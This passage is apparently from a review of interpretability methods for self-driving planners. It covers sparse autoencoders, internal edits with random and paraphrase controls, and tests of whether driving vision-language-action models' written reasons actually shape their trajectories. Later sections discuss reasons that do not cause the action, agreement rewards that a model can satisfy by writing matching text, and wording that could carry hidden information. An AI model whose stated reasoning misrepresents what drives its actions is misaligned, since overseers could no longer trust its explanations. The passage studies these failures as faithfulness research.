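Tang and colleagues ran the test to support their own network, CausalVAD. CausalVAD groups the queries of a trained VAD into a few typical patterns, such as common road layouts, and learns to subtract the part of each query that these patterns predict. This is meant to stop the planner from, for example, slowing at every junction because other cars usually slow there. Under the strongest agent noise, CausalVAD's collision rate rose from 0.11% to only 0.38%, and Tang and colleagues present this stability as proof that they had removed false associations.

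A planner that ignored other road users completely would be even more stable, so the test would also need evidence that CausalVAD still responds when a relevant car brakes or cuts in. The paper's cut-in examples suggest that it does, but they are individual scenes. The supplement is also worded more cautiously than the main text. It describes the method as a practical approximation of causal adjustment, not as proof that the network has identified the true causes.

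### Features found without labels

In the experiments so far, a person chose the quantity in advance, such as a vehicle's future position. A sparse autoencoder instead starts from the features and looks for recurring parts. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that this is needed because a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes parts of many quantities.

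The autoencoder is a small network that turns a layer's features $x$ into a code $z$, which is usually longer than $x$ but mostly zeros, and then rebuilds the features from that code. In its simplest form,

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(Wx), \qquad \hat x = Dz,$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers in the code and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts $W$ and $D$ to make $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible. Each entry in the code, called a sparse feature here, controls how much of one direction, a column of $D$, goes into the reconstruction.

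Suppose the layer's features are two numbers, currently $(1.2, 1.6)$, and the autoencoder has the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The first two directions can rebuild the features together, but the third can rebuild them alone with a value of 2, so an autoencoder limited to one active entry uses the third. If this entry is usually active when the car ahead is braking, a researcher might name it "lead car braking". Setting the entry to zero suppresses it. Raising it to 4, which is called steering, changes the features to $(2.4, 3.2)$. The later layers then run on the altered features.

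Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, applied this to GTRS, a planner that builds on Hydra-MDP and has a separate head for each named score. They placed the autoencoder directly before the scoring heads and gave it 256 sparse features, with 64 active at a time. They named each feature by looking at the scenes that activated it most strongly. To measure how much the scores depended on each value, they replaced one value at a time with its average and recorded the change in every score.

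A group of sparse features that were active when there was a car ahead influenced all the scores, including the one for obeying traffic lights. GTRS's traffic-light score therefore responds partly to other cars, not only to what it is named after. Motzkus and Bernhard think the planner had learned that a car close ahead often means a junction or a light. For trajectories likely to hit the car ahead, the same features had a much stronger effect on the collision scores, as they should.

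A feature's activity did not always match its influence on the plan. In one scene, a sparse feature associated with yellow markings at left turns was highly active but counted against the chosen trajectory, which went straight. In another planner, iPad, removing the rear camera's image left the sparse features unchanged, so traffic behind the car is unlikely to explain that planner's choices.

The researchers then suppressed three sparse features in GTRS. They chose one because it lowered several scores, and the other two because they were closely correlated with it. The results are on a scale from 0 to 1.

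| Measure | Before suppression | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The original planner, without the autoencoder, had an EPDMS of 0.524, so the edited version scored higher than both. But Motzkus and Bernhard report no test in which they suppressed three other sparse features chosen at random. Such a test would matter because small disturbances had large effects. With nothing suppressed, one autoencoder lowered the EPDMS to 0.418 and another raised it to 0.552, although both preserved more than 98% of the variation in the features.

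The fall in progress suggests that the edit made the car more cautious. The paper does not explain what the three sparse features represent, so the experiment changed the driving without giving an understandable reason for the planner's original choices.

Gagvani and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on their one-camera planner. They grouped sparse features that were often active in the same scenes, and found that the most active group identified the route command (left, right or straight) in 98.3% of scenes. The planner receives this command as an input, so the result shows only that its internal features retain the information. Two of the groups also separated slow from fast driving on straight routes, but the car's past motion is also an input.

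Their image edits are more informative. They changed green lights to red or added stop signs or pedestrians, while keeping the route command and past motion fixed. In one scene, the red light changed the chosen trajectory from driving on to a full stop. They also recorded how each sparse feature responded to the edited image. In a separate test, they increased each sparse feature directly and measured the change in braking.

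If a sparse feature is part of why the car stops, it should rise when the light turns red, and increasing it should make the car brake. The directions of these two effects matched in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. The correlation between their sizes was 0.172, so a sparse feature's response to the image accounted for only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. The planner clearly responded to the red light in the example, but a sparse feature's response to the light is a poor guide to how the planner turns that light into braking. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, a 2025 study of language models, describes a similar gap between how easy a sparse feature is to interpret and how useful it is for steering a model's output.

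The newest work extends the method to driving world models, which predict how a scene will develop as well as what the car should do. In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared sparse features from three such models with labels for cars, roads, traffic lights and the relations between them. They warn that a feature's agreement with the labels, as they measure it, does not indicate that the feature is causally relevant. They prevented simulated at-fault collisions by editing sparse features, but only in two selected scenes from the data they used for fitting.

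Their results also show how much a sparse description can leave out. On the smaller of two datasets, a standard autoencoder preserved 59% of the variation in the models' features on average, and the best of the new methods preserved 67%. The third that even the best method lost could include information that determines the action.

### Sparse features and supervised heads

A supervised head outputs a quantity with a fixed meaning. If it outputs a gap of 20 metres, an engineer can measure the real gap and calculate the error. A sparse feature's name is a person's interpretation of the scenes that activate it, and several features can share one name. Motzkus and Bernhard found many features that were active when there was a car ahead but differed in how sensitive they were to its distance, type and colour.

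However, a head outputs only the quantities its designers chose. Nobody would have trained GTRS to output "how much the car ahead affects the traffic-light score", and displaying the score would not have revealed the connection. Like a probe, an autoencoder trained on a frozen network can't add a quantity to the network's features.

Sparse features are closer to the decision in these two studies largely because the researchers placed the autoencoder on the path to the scores or trajectories. Editing the layer directly along a probe's direction would have that same advantage. Researchers can also combine a head with an autoencoder, using the head's labels to help name a sparse feature and then editing the feature to test whether the planner uses it.

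Gagvani and colleagues trained a small module to correct the planner's choice among its candidate trajectories. The module reduced the average position error by 3.44% when given the sparse features, and it achieved 80% of that improvement when given the original features. Most of the useful information was therefore accessible without the autoencoder.

### Unnatural states and unspecific effects

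An edit can put the network in a state that no real scene would produce. Features set to zero do not necessarily mean "no object here", and a halved speed contradicts the motion visible in the images. If the plan changes, the planner may be reacting to this unrealistic state rather than to the intended meaning of the edit.

Changing the whole scene doesn't always avoid this problem. When Jeon and colleagues removed all the other vehicles from their simulations, the policies left the road more often, although an empty road should be easier to drive on. They concluded that the policies partly relied on other vehicles in a spurious way. But the training data contained few scenes with only one car, so the empty road was also unfamiliar. Even a policy that used other vehicles only to avoid them might drive badly there, which makes the two explanations difficult to separate.

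Replacing a value with its average often disrupts the network less than setting it to zero, but an average can be unrealistic too. If other cars are usually in the left or right lane, their average position is in the middle lane, possibly right in front of the self-driving car. It is better to take the replacement from a real scene that differs from the original only in the quantity being tested. Researchers can also increase the edit gradually and check that the network's other outputs remain sensible.

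Even a realistic edit may have an effect that any disturbance of the same size would produce. Researchers can check for this by repeating the experiment with random directions or randomly chosen objects, as Elazar and colleagues did for language models. As a control of this kind, Guo and colleagues inserted an irrelevant object into their artificial scenes and measured how stable the plan was, with 1 meaning that the plan did not change.

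| Objects deleted | Stability | Share of objects deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0 |
| Chosen at random | 0.88 | 13 |
| Lowest detection confidence | 0.92 | 13 |
| Chosen by influence and physical score | 0.97 | 13 |
| All with a low physical score | 0.99 | 67 |

Random deletion produced 40% of the full method's improvement, so the careful choice of objects cannot explain all of it. The amount deleted also matters, since the most stable planner, shown in the last row, lost two thirds of its objects.

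The table also depends on a stability test that is independent of the edit. Guo and colleagues first considered measuring stability by removing every object with a low physical score. If the edit had already removed all those objects, the planner would score a perfect 1.00 because the test would have nothing left to remove. Inserting new objects instead avoids this circularity.

An edit should also change the plan in the right direction. Putting a car in the path should make the plan slow down or steer around it, and moving the car away should not. This check is stricter than asking whether the plan changed at all, and a result can look much weaker under it, as Gagvani's 61% shows.

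### Backup causes and partial explanations

Deleting one cause at a time can miss causes that back each other up. Suppose a red light and a pedestrian each require braking at 3 metres per second squared, and the planner applies the stronger of the two demands:

$$b = \max(b_{\text{light}},\, b_{\text{pedestrian}}) = \max(3, 3) = 3.$$

Deleting either the light or the pedestrian alone leaves the braking at 3. An audit that deletes one object at a time would therefore give both an influence of zero, even though deleting them together would cut the braking to zero. Testing pairs and larger sets solves this in principle, but 50 objects already form 1,225 pairs. Guo and colleagues leave a test of whole sets to future work, partly because a shortcut could also be spread thinly over many of the planner's queries.

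A planner may depend on relevant objects nine times as much as on irrelevant ones, on average across 81 frames, and still have braked for the wrong reason in one of them. To explain a particular action, an engineer has to make the edits in that scene. They also have to let the car drive the edited plan to see whether the difference matters, because the planner may correct a small shift at the next step or add to it. Guo, Tang and Gagvani all measured the effects of their internal edits open-loop.

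Finally, an internal edit leaves open what caused the internal quantity. The plan may depend on a feature that researchers have named "pedestrian", while the feature itself depends on the crossing's painted stripes. Combining an image edit with an internal edit can test the whole route. Let $m(x)$ be the value of the feature for the original images $x$, and let $x'$ be the same images with the pedestrian erased. The engineer compares three runs, with illustrative results:

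| Images | Feature value | Braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, $x$ | $m(x)$ | 3.0 |
| Pedestrian erased, $x'$ | $m(x')$ | 1.0 |
| Pedestrian erased, $x'$ | Restored to $m(x)$ | 2.6 |

Erasing the pedestrian lowers the braking by 2.0, and restoring the feature brings back 1.6 of that. If the controls show that the effect is specific to this feature, then restoring it is enough to reproduce 80% of the pedestrian's effect in this scene. A display based on the feature would then give a largely faithful reason for the extra braking, but not for the braking of 1.0 that remained after the pedestrian was erased.

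## Stated reasons as a forced output

Developers train some driving networks to also output a reason for the action, either as a label or as a sentence such as "slow down because a pedestrian is crossing". Such a sentence reads more like an explanation than an occupancy map or a collision score does, but the network learns to produce it in much the same way, by matching examples.

### Reasons chosen from a list

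In *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) built BDD-OIA, a dataset of 22,924 five-second clips from busy streets. Annotators marked which of four actions were possible (moving forward, stopping or slowing, going left, going right) and which of 21 reasons applied, such as a green light or a person in the way.

The network picks out ten detected objects, combines their features with features of the whole scene, and predicts actions and reasons from the result. The reasons come from a side branch trained jointly with the actions.

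Xu and colleagues scored both outputs by their F1 against the annotators' labels. Training on reasons as well as actions raised the action score from 0.675 to 0.734, which they attribute to the network learning from the reason labels what causes each action. The jointly trained network scored 0.422 on reasons, while a version trained only on reasons scored 0.418. That version made no decisions for its reasons to explain, so the reason score must mostly measure how well a network describes the street. Researchers still train and test on the dataset, for example in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2026).

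### Sentences aligned with the controller's attention

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues tried to tie the reason more closely to the driving. For their dataset, BDD-X, annotators watched 77 hours of video, imagined themselves as driving instructors, and wrote down what the driver did and why. The researchers trained a controller to predict acceleration and change of course, froze it, and then trained a text generator on the annotators' sentences. The generator receives the controller's commands but sends nothing back, so editing the text cannot change the driving.

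The controller uses attention weights to combine features from different parts of the image. In one version, the generator uses the features that the controller has already weighted. In another, it has its own attention weights and an added loss,

$$L_a = \lambda_a \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\alpha^c_t \,\Vert\, \alpha^j_t\big),$$

where $\alpha^c_t$ and $\alpha^j_t$ are the attention weights of the controller and the generator at time $t$. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two are identical and grows when the generator neglects regions that the controller weighted heavily.

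The researchers used a standard captioning score to measure how closely the wording matched the annotators' reasons, and asked three judges whether each reason was correct for the video.

| Text generator | Match with annotators' wording | Judged correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 61.99 | 64.0 |
| Own attention, with the added loss | 69.52 | 66.0 |
| Controller's attention | 66.09 | 62.4 |

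The judges rated 250 clips, so the largest gap in the last column is nine clips.

Both measures give high scores to explanations that match what an observer would say. Suppose a controller slows the car because its speed was already falling, while a pedestrian happens to be crossing. The explanation "because a pedestrian is crossing" would match the annotator's and satisfy the judges, and the true reason would be marked wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that nobody can collect the controller's real reasons. They describe the benefit of alignment as making explanations more plausible to people. Alignment is still a step towards faithfulness. Attention to a region doesn't prove that the region affects the command, so they suggest keeping only the regions that do, and leave that to future work.

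### Reasoning written before the trajectory

Newer systems often put the text first. A vision-language-action (VLA) model builds on a language model that accepts images, and it outputs a trajectory as well as text. Let $x$ be the images, the car's recent motion and any instructions, $c$ the written reasoning and $\tau$ the trajectory. The model generates the two in order:

$$p(c, \tau \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\; p(\tau \mid c, x).$$

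Because $c$ appears in the last factor, the text can affect the action. But $x$ appears there too, so the text is a planner input and not a bottleneck. If the text only repeats what the planner can get from $x$, the planner may learn not to use it, just as the toy network didn't use the gap it reported correctly.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write one sentence linking a driving decision to its cause. A separate part of the model then turns random noise into a trajectory. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), this part attends to the model's stored features for the images, motion history, instructions and reasoning together. One training loss compares the sentence with a reference sentence, and another compares the trajectory with the recorded one. Neither loss directly penalizes the model for ignoring the sentence when it produces the trajectory.

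*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) describes a stricter design in which the last stage of the reasoning, the stated manoeuvre, is a bottleneck. Overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" would then have to make the car turn right.

Some models are further from this than Alpamayo. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) had to exclude OmniDrive from *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* because its planner does not receive the reasoning at all. In ORION, the planner receives an internal vector that depends on the text, but not the text itself.

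### DriveMind's models with and without reasoning

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a driving model plans better when it writes out its reasons. The researchers built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 moments from recorded real-world driving. The language model GPT-4.1, whose inputs included the human driver's future path, wrote a scene description, a causal analysis and a decision for each moment. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of one VLA model, withholding different parts of the data from each. The table gives scores out of 100 for three-second plans.

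| What the model had in training and testing | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, motion, route and reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15 |
| The same without reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55 |
| Motion and route only | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45 |
| Images and reasoning only | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58 |

Reasoning made almost no difference to the scores, though the collision rate was slightly lower with it. Removing the images made no difference either. If a model can score 92 without images, this kind of test is unlikely to detect any benefit from reasoning about the road. The comparison is also between separately trained models, so it shows that a model can score well without reasoning, but not whether a model that writes reasons uses them.

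To test that, Song and colleagues took the model trained with reasoning and replaced its written decision with an incompatible one from another scene. The scores barely changed, at 92.39 and 92.17. This is more direct evidence, although they did not report how far the trajectories shifted.

One test mirrored the sideways part of the car's past motion, so that a history of drifting left became one of drifting right. The planned direction also reversed. In every sample inspected, however, the text still gave a sensible reason for the original direction, which matched the images but was the opposite of the new plan.

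### Five false reasons at a green light

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) replaced each model's whole reasoning with reasons that contradicted the scene. In the recording, the car accelerates straight through a green light. The five replacements, injected one at a time, called for caution because of a pedestrian, emergency braking for a red light, hard acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. A planner that followed the text would produce five clearly different trajectories.

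The trajectories of two driving models, OpenREAD and Alpamayo-1.5, stayed bunched together when the images were available. When the researchers hid the images, OpenREAD's trajectories began to spread apart, and hiding its motion history as well spread them further. Alpamayo-1.5's trajectories did not spread under any condition.

Text can evidently affect OpenREAD's actions, but the images override it. That is desirable in this scene, since a car should not brake hard at a green light because a sentence calls the light red. A planner could discount text that conflicts with the images and still rely on text that agrees with them, and injecting false reasons can't rule this out. The test also covers only one scene, and Chembu and colleagues plot the trajectories without giving measured distances.

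A larger part of the benchmark consisted of 1,000 cases in which the prompt described a change to the scene and asked for a new trajectory. ORION's trajectory stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of them. WiseAD, the most responsive model, changed its plan appropriately in 48.7% of the cases it answered. The researchers supplied the text in these cases, so the results are only indirect evidence about reasons that a model writes itself.

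### Edited meanings and a paraphrase control

Manalu and colleagues measured the effect of editing a model's own reasoning in hundreds of scenes. Any change of wording might disturb the trajectory a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

$$\Delta = D(\tau_{\text{edit}}, \tau_0) - D(\tau_{\text{paraphrase}}, \tau_0).$$

Here $\tau_0$ is the trajectory that follows the unedited text and $D$ is the average distance between two trajectories. If an edit shifts the plan by 0.8 metres and a paraphrase shifts it by 0.3, then $\Delta$ is 0.5 metres.

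Two edits removed the content, one by deleting the text and the other by replacing it with filler of the same length. Three changed the decision, using either a free rewrite, a fixed negating sentence or a sentence from another scene. For comparison, the last column gives the shift when the researchers blanked the cameras. All distances are in metres.

| Model and dataset | Deleted | Filler | Rewritten | Negated | From another scene | Cameras blank |
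|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

Deleting the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than most changes to its meaning did. Perhaps these models need something in the position the text usually occupies. An engineer who tested only deletion could easily have taken its effect as proof that the stated reasons matter.

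Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Deleting its sentence had no more effect than paraphrasing it, but changing the decision stated in it moved the plan by about half a metre or more, so a deletion test alone would have missed the sentence's influence on the plan. The planner can probably recover the decision from its other inputs when the sentence is missing.

The result for Alpamayo-1.5 conflicts with the green-light test. Averages over 349 driving events deserve more weight than plots of one scene, and a half-metre shift might be hard to see on a plot. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) also cites VLADriveBench, a CARLA simulator study that found that Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning affects its actions and ORION's does not.

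Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and action weak, partly because changing the meaning of the reasoning had at most 19.5% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, since blank cameras remove everything the model can see. The rewritten decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory by 2.09 metres, roughly the width of a car, but the distances don't show whether the plan moved in the direction the new text described.

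The edits also change the reason and the decision together. One of them turned "stop to yield to the pedestrian" into a statement that the path was clear and the car should proceed. A planner that responded only to "stop" and "proceed" would react just as strongly to this edit. A test of the reason would keep "stop" and replace the pedestrian with, say, a red light, but none of the three studies reports one. Alpamayo's sentences usually state the decision before the cause. Since a language model writes its words in order, the written cause can't have influenced the written decision in those sentences, although the model may have represented the cause internally beforehand.

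### Erasing the object named in the reason

The same researchers also tested whether the reasons depend on the images. They erased the object a model had named as its reason, along with its shadows and reflections, and ran the model again. This produced between 104 and 164 usable cases for each of three models (they left out ORION). The new reasoning never treated the missing object as still present.

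The text therefore responds to the scene, unlike a fixed template. But the new trajectory did not always follow the manoeuvre described in the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text first described nudging right because of a stopped truck. After the truck was erased, the text described nudging left because of another vehicle, but the trajectory stayed about the same. The truck was therefore probably not the reason for the original path. Manalu and colleagues inspected these cases by hand and do not report how often such mismatches occur.

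Without edits, AutoVLA's trajectory ended on the side that its text had stated in 187 of 202 cases on DriveLM, while Alpamayo-1.5's did so in only 71 of 155. Yet AutoVLA's plans hardly depended on the meaning of its text, and Alpamayo-1.5's depended on it more than any other model's. Text and trajectory can agree because both follow from the same images and instructions, so agreement is poor evidence that one caused the other.

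The low figure for Alpamayo-1.5 may be partly an artefact of measuring the car's movement against its initial heading. On a road that curves right, a car can nudge left within its lane and still end up to the right of that heading. Yu and colleagues compared trajectories with the lane instead, and had people check 150 of the model's outputs. The reviewers judged a third of the reasons unreliable, mostly because the scene did not support them. Of the 100 reliable reasons, 74 matched the trajectory.

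### Training that rewards agreement

Developers can respond that these models need better training. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning stage that rewards good reasoning, agreement between reasoning and action, and a good trajectory. According to Manalu and colleagues, the Alpamayo-R1 they tested had not received reinforcement learning, whereas Alpamayo-1.5 had. The effect of negating the decision was 0.10 metres in Alpamayo-R1 and 0.60 metres in Alpamayo-1.5, so this training may well strengthen the path from text to action. But in both models, the trajectory's side matched the stated side about half the time.

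A reward for agreement between a model's text and its trajectory doesn't specify which of the two should change. *WorkDrive* (2026) multiplies a reward for correct format by a score for how well the declared manoeuvre matches the curve of the trajectory. A model can score well by planning a left turn from the car's motion history and learning to write "turn left" in the same situations. Foutter and colleagues show formally that a model that computes its trajectory from its reasoning must produce consistent text, but that a model can also produce consistent text while computing the trajectory another way.

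In 200 scenes, they found that reinforcement learning often improved Alpamayo's trajectories even when its reasoning stayed the same or got worse. Instead of training only for agreement between text and action, they used a trained critic that also checks whether the text fits the scene and whether each step follows from the one before. The critic improved their consistency-based measure of faithfulness by 4% over training for agreement alone, and made the model 1.6 times as responsive to rare changes in artificial test scenes. The second result is more persuasive, because a model can't respond to a changed scene merely by writing coherent sentences.

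Rewarding agreement may also make a model worse at answering questions about causes. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% of Chembu and colleagues' questions about causes correctly, while a general model from the family it builds on answered 70.6%. OpenREAD, whose training rewards correct answers separately from the trajectory, scored only 2.3 points below its own base model. Chembu and colleagues suggest that Alpamayo's reward ties its reasoning too closely to typical driving, but this hypothesis is based on three models that differ in other ways.

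Even an unfaithful reason can be a useful check. Yu and colleagues found that when the stated reason was reliable, 7 of the 26 trajectories that contradicted it were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched it. A monitor could use such a contradiction as a warning without assuming that the text caused the plan.

### Lessons for occupancy and affordances

The paraphrase control has an equivalent for maps and distances. An engineer who moves a predicted pedestrian into the road should compare the effect with that of a harmless change, such as redrawing the same patch with slightly different probabilities. The result for Alpamayo-1.5 also applies here, since a planner that works without an occupancy map may still respond to a wrong one.

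Stated reasons are harder to score than forecasts, because later sensor data can show whether a forecast was right, but no recording contains the reason for a network's action. Most stated reasons also include the decision, while occupancy maps and distances do not, so editing a map is a cleaner test of whether the plan depends on the scene than editing a stated reason.

Text is also less precise. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 171 papers, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a rubbish bin and a stalled car differ greatly in language but are equally important to avoid. They consider occupancy and similar outputs closer to the quantities that determine safe driving.

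Making text the only route to the action, as some systems do with affordances, would be difficult. "Slow down for the pedestrian" leaves out how far away the pedestrian is. And if developers trained the text and the planner together, the wording could carry hidden information, much as probabilities do in a leaking bottleneck. If a message has ten places where the model can choose between two synonyms, it has 1,024 possible versions. The planner could learn to brake differently for each, even though a passenger would read the same reason in all of them.
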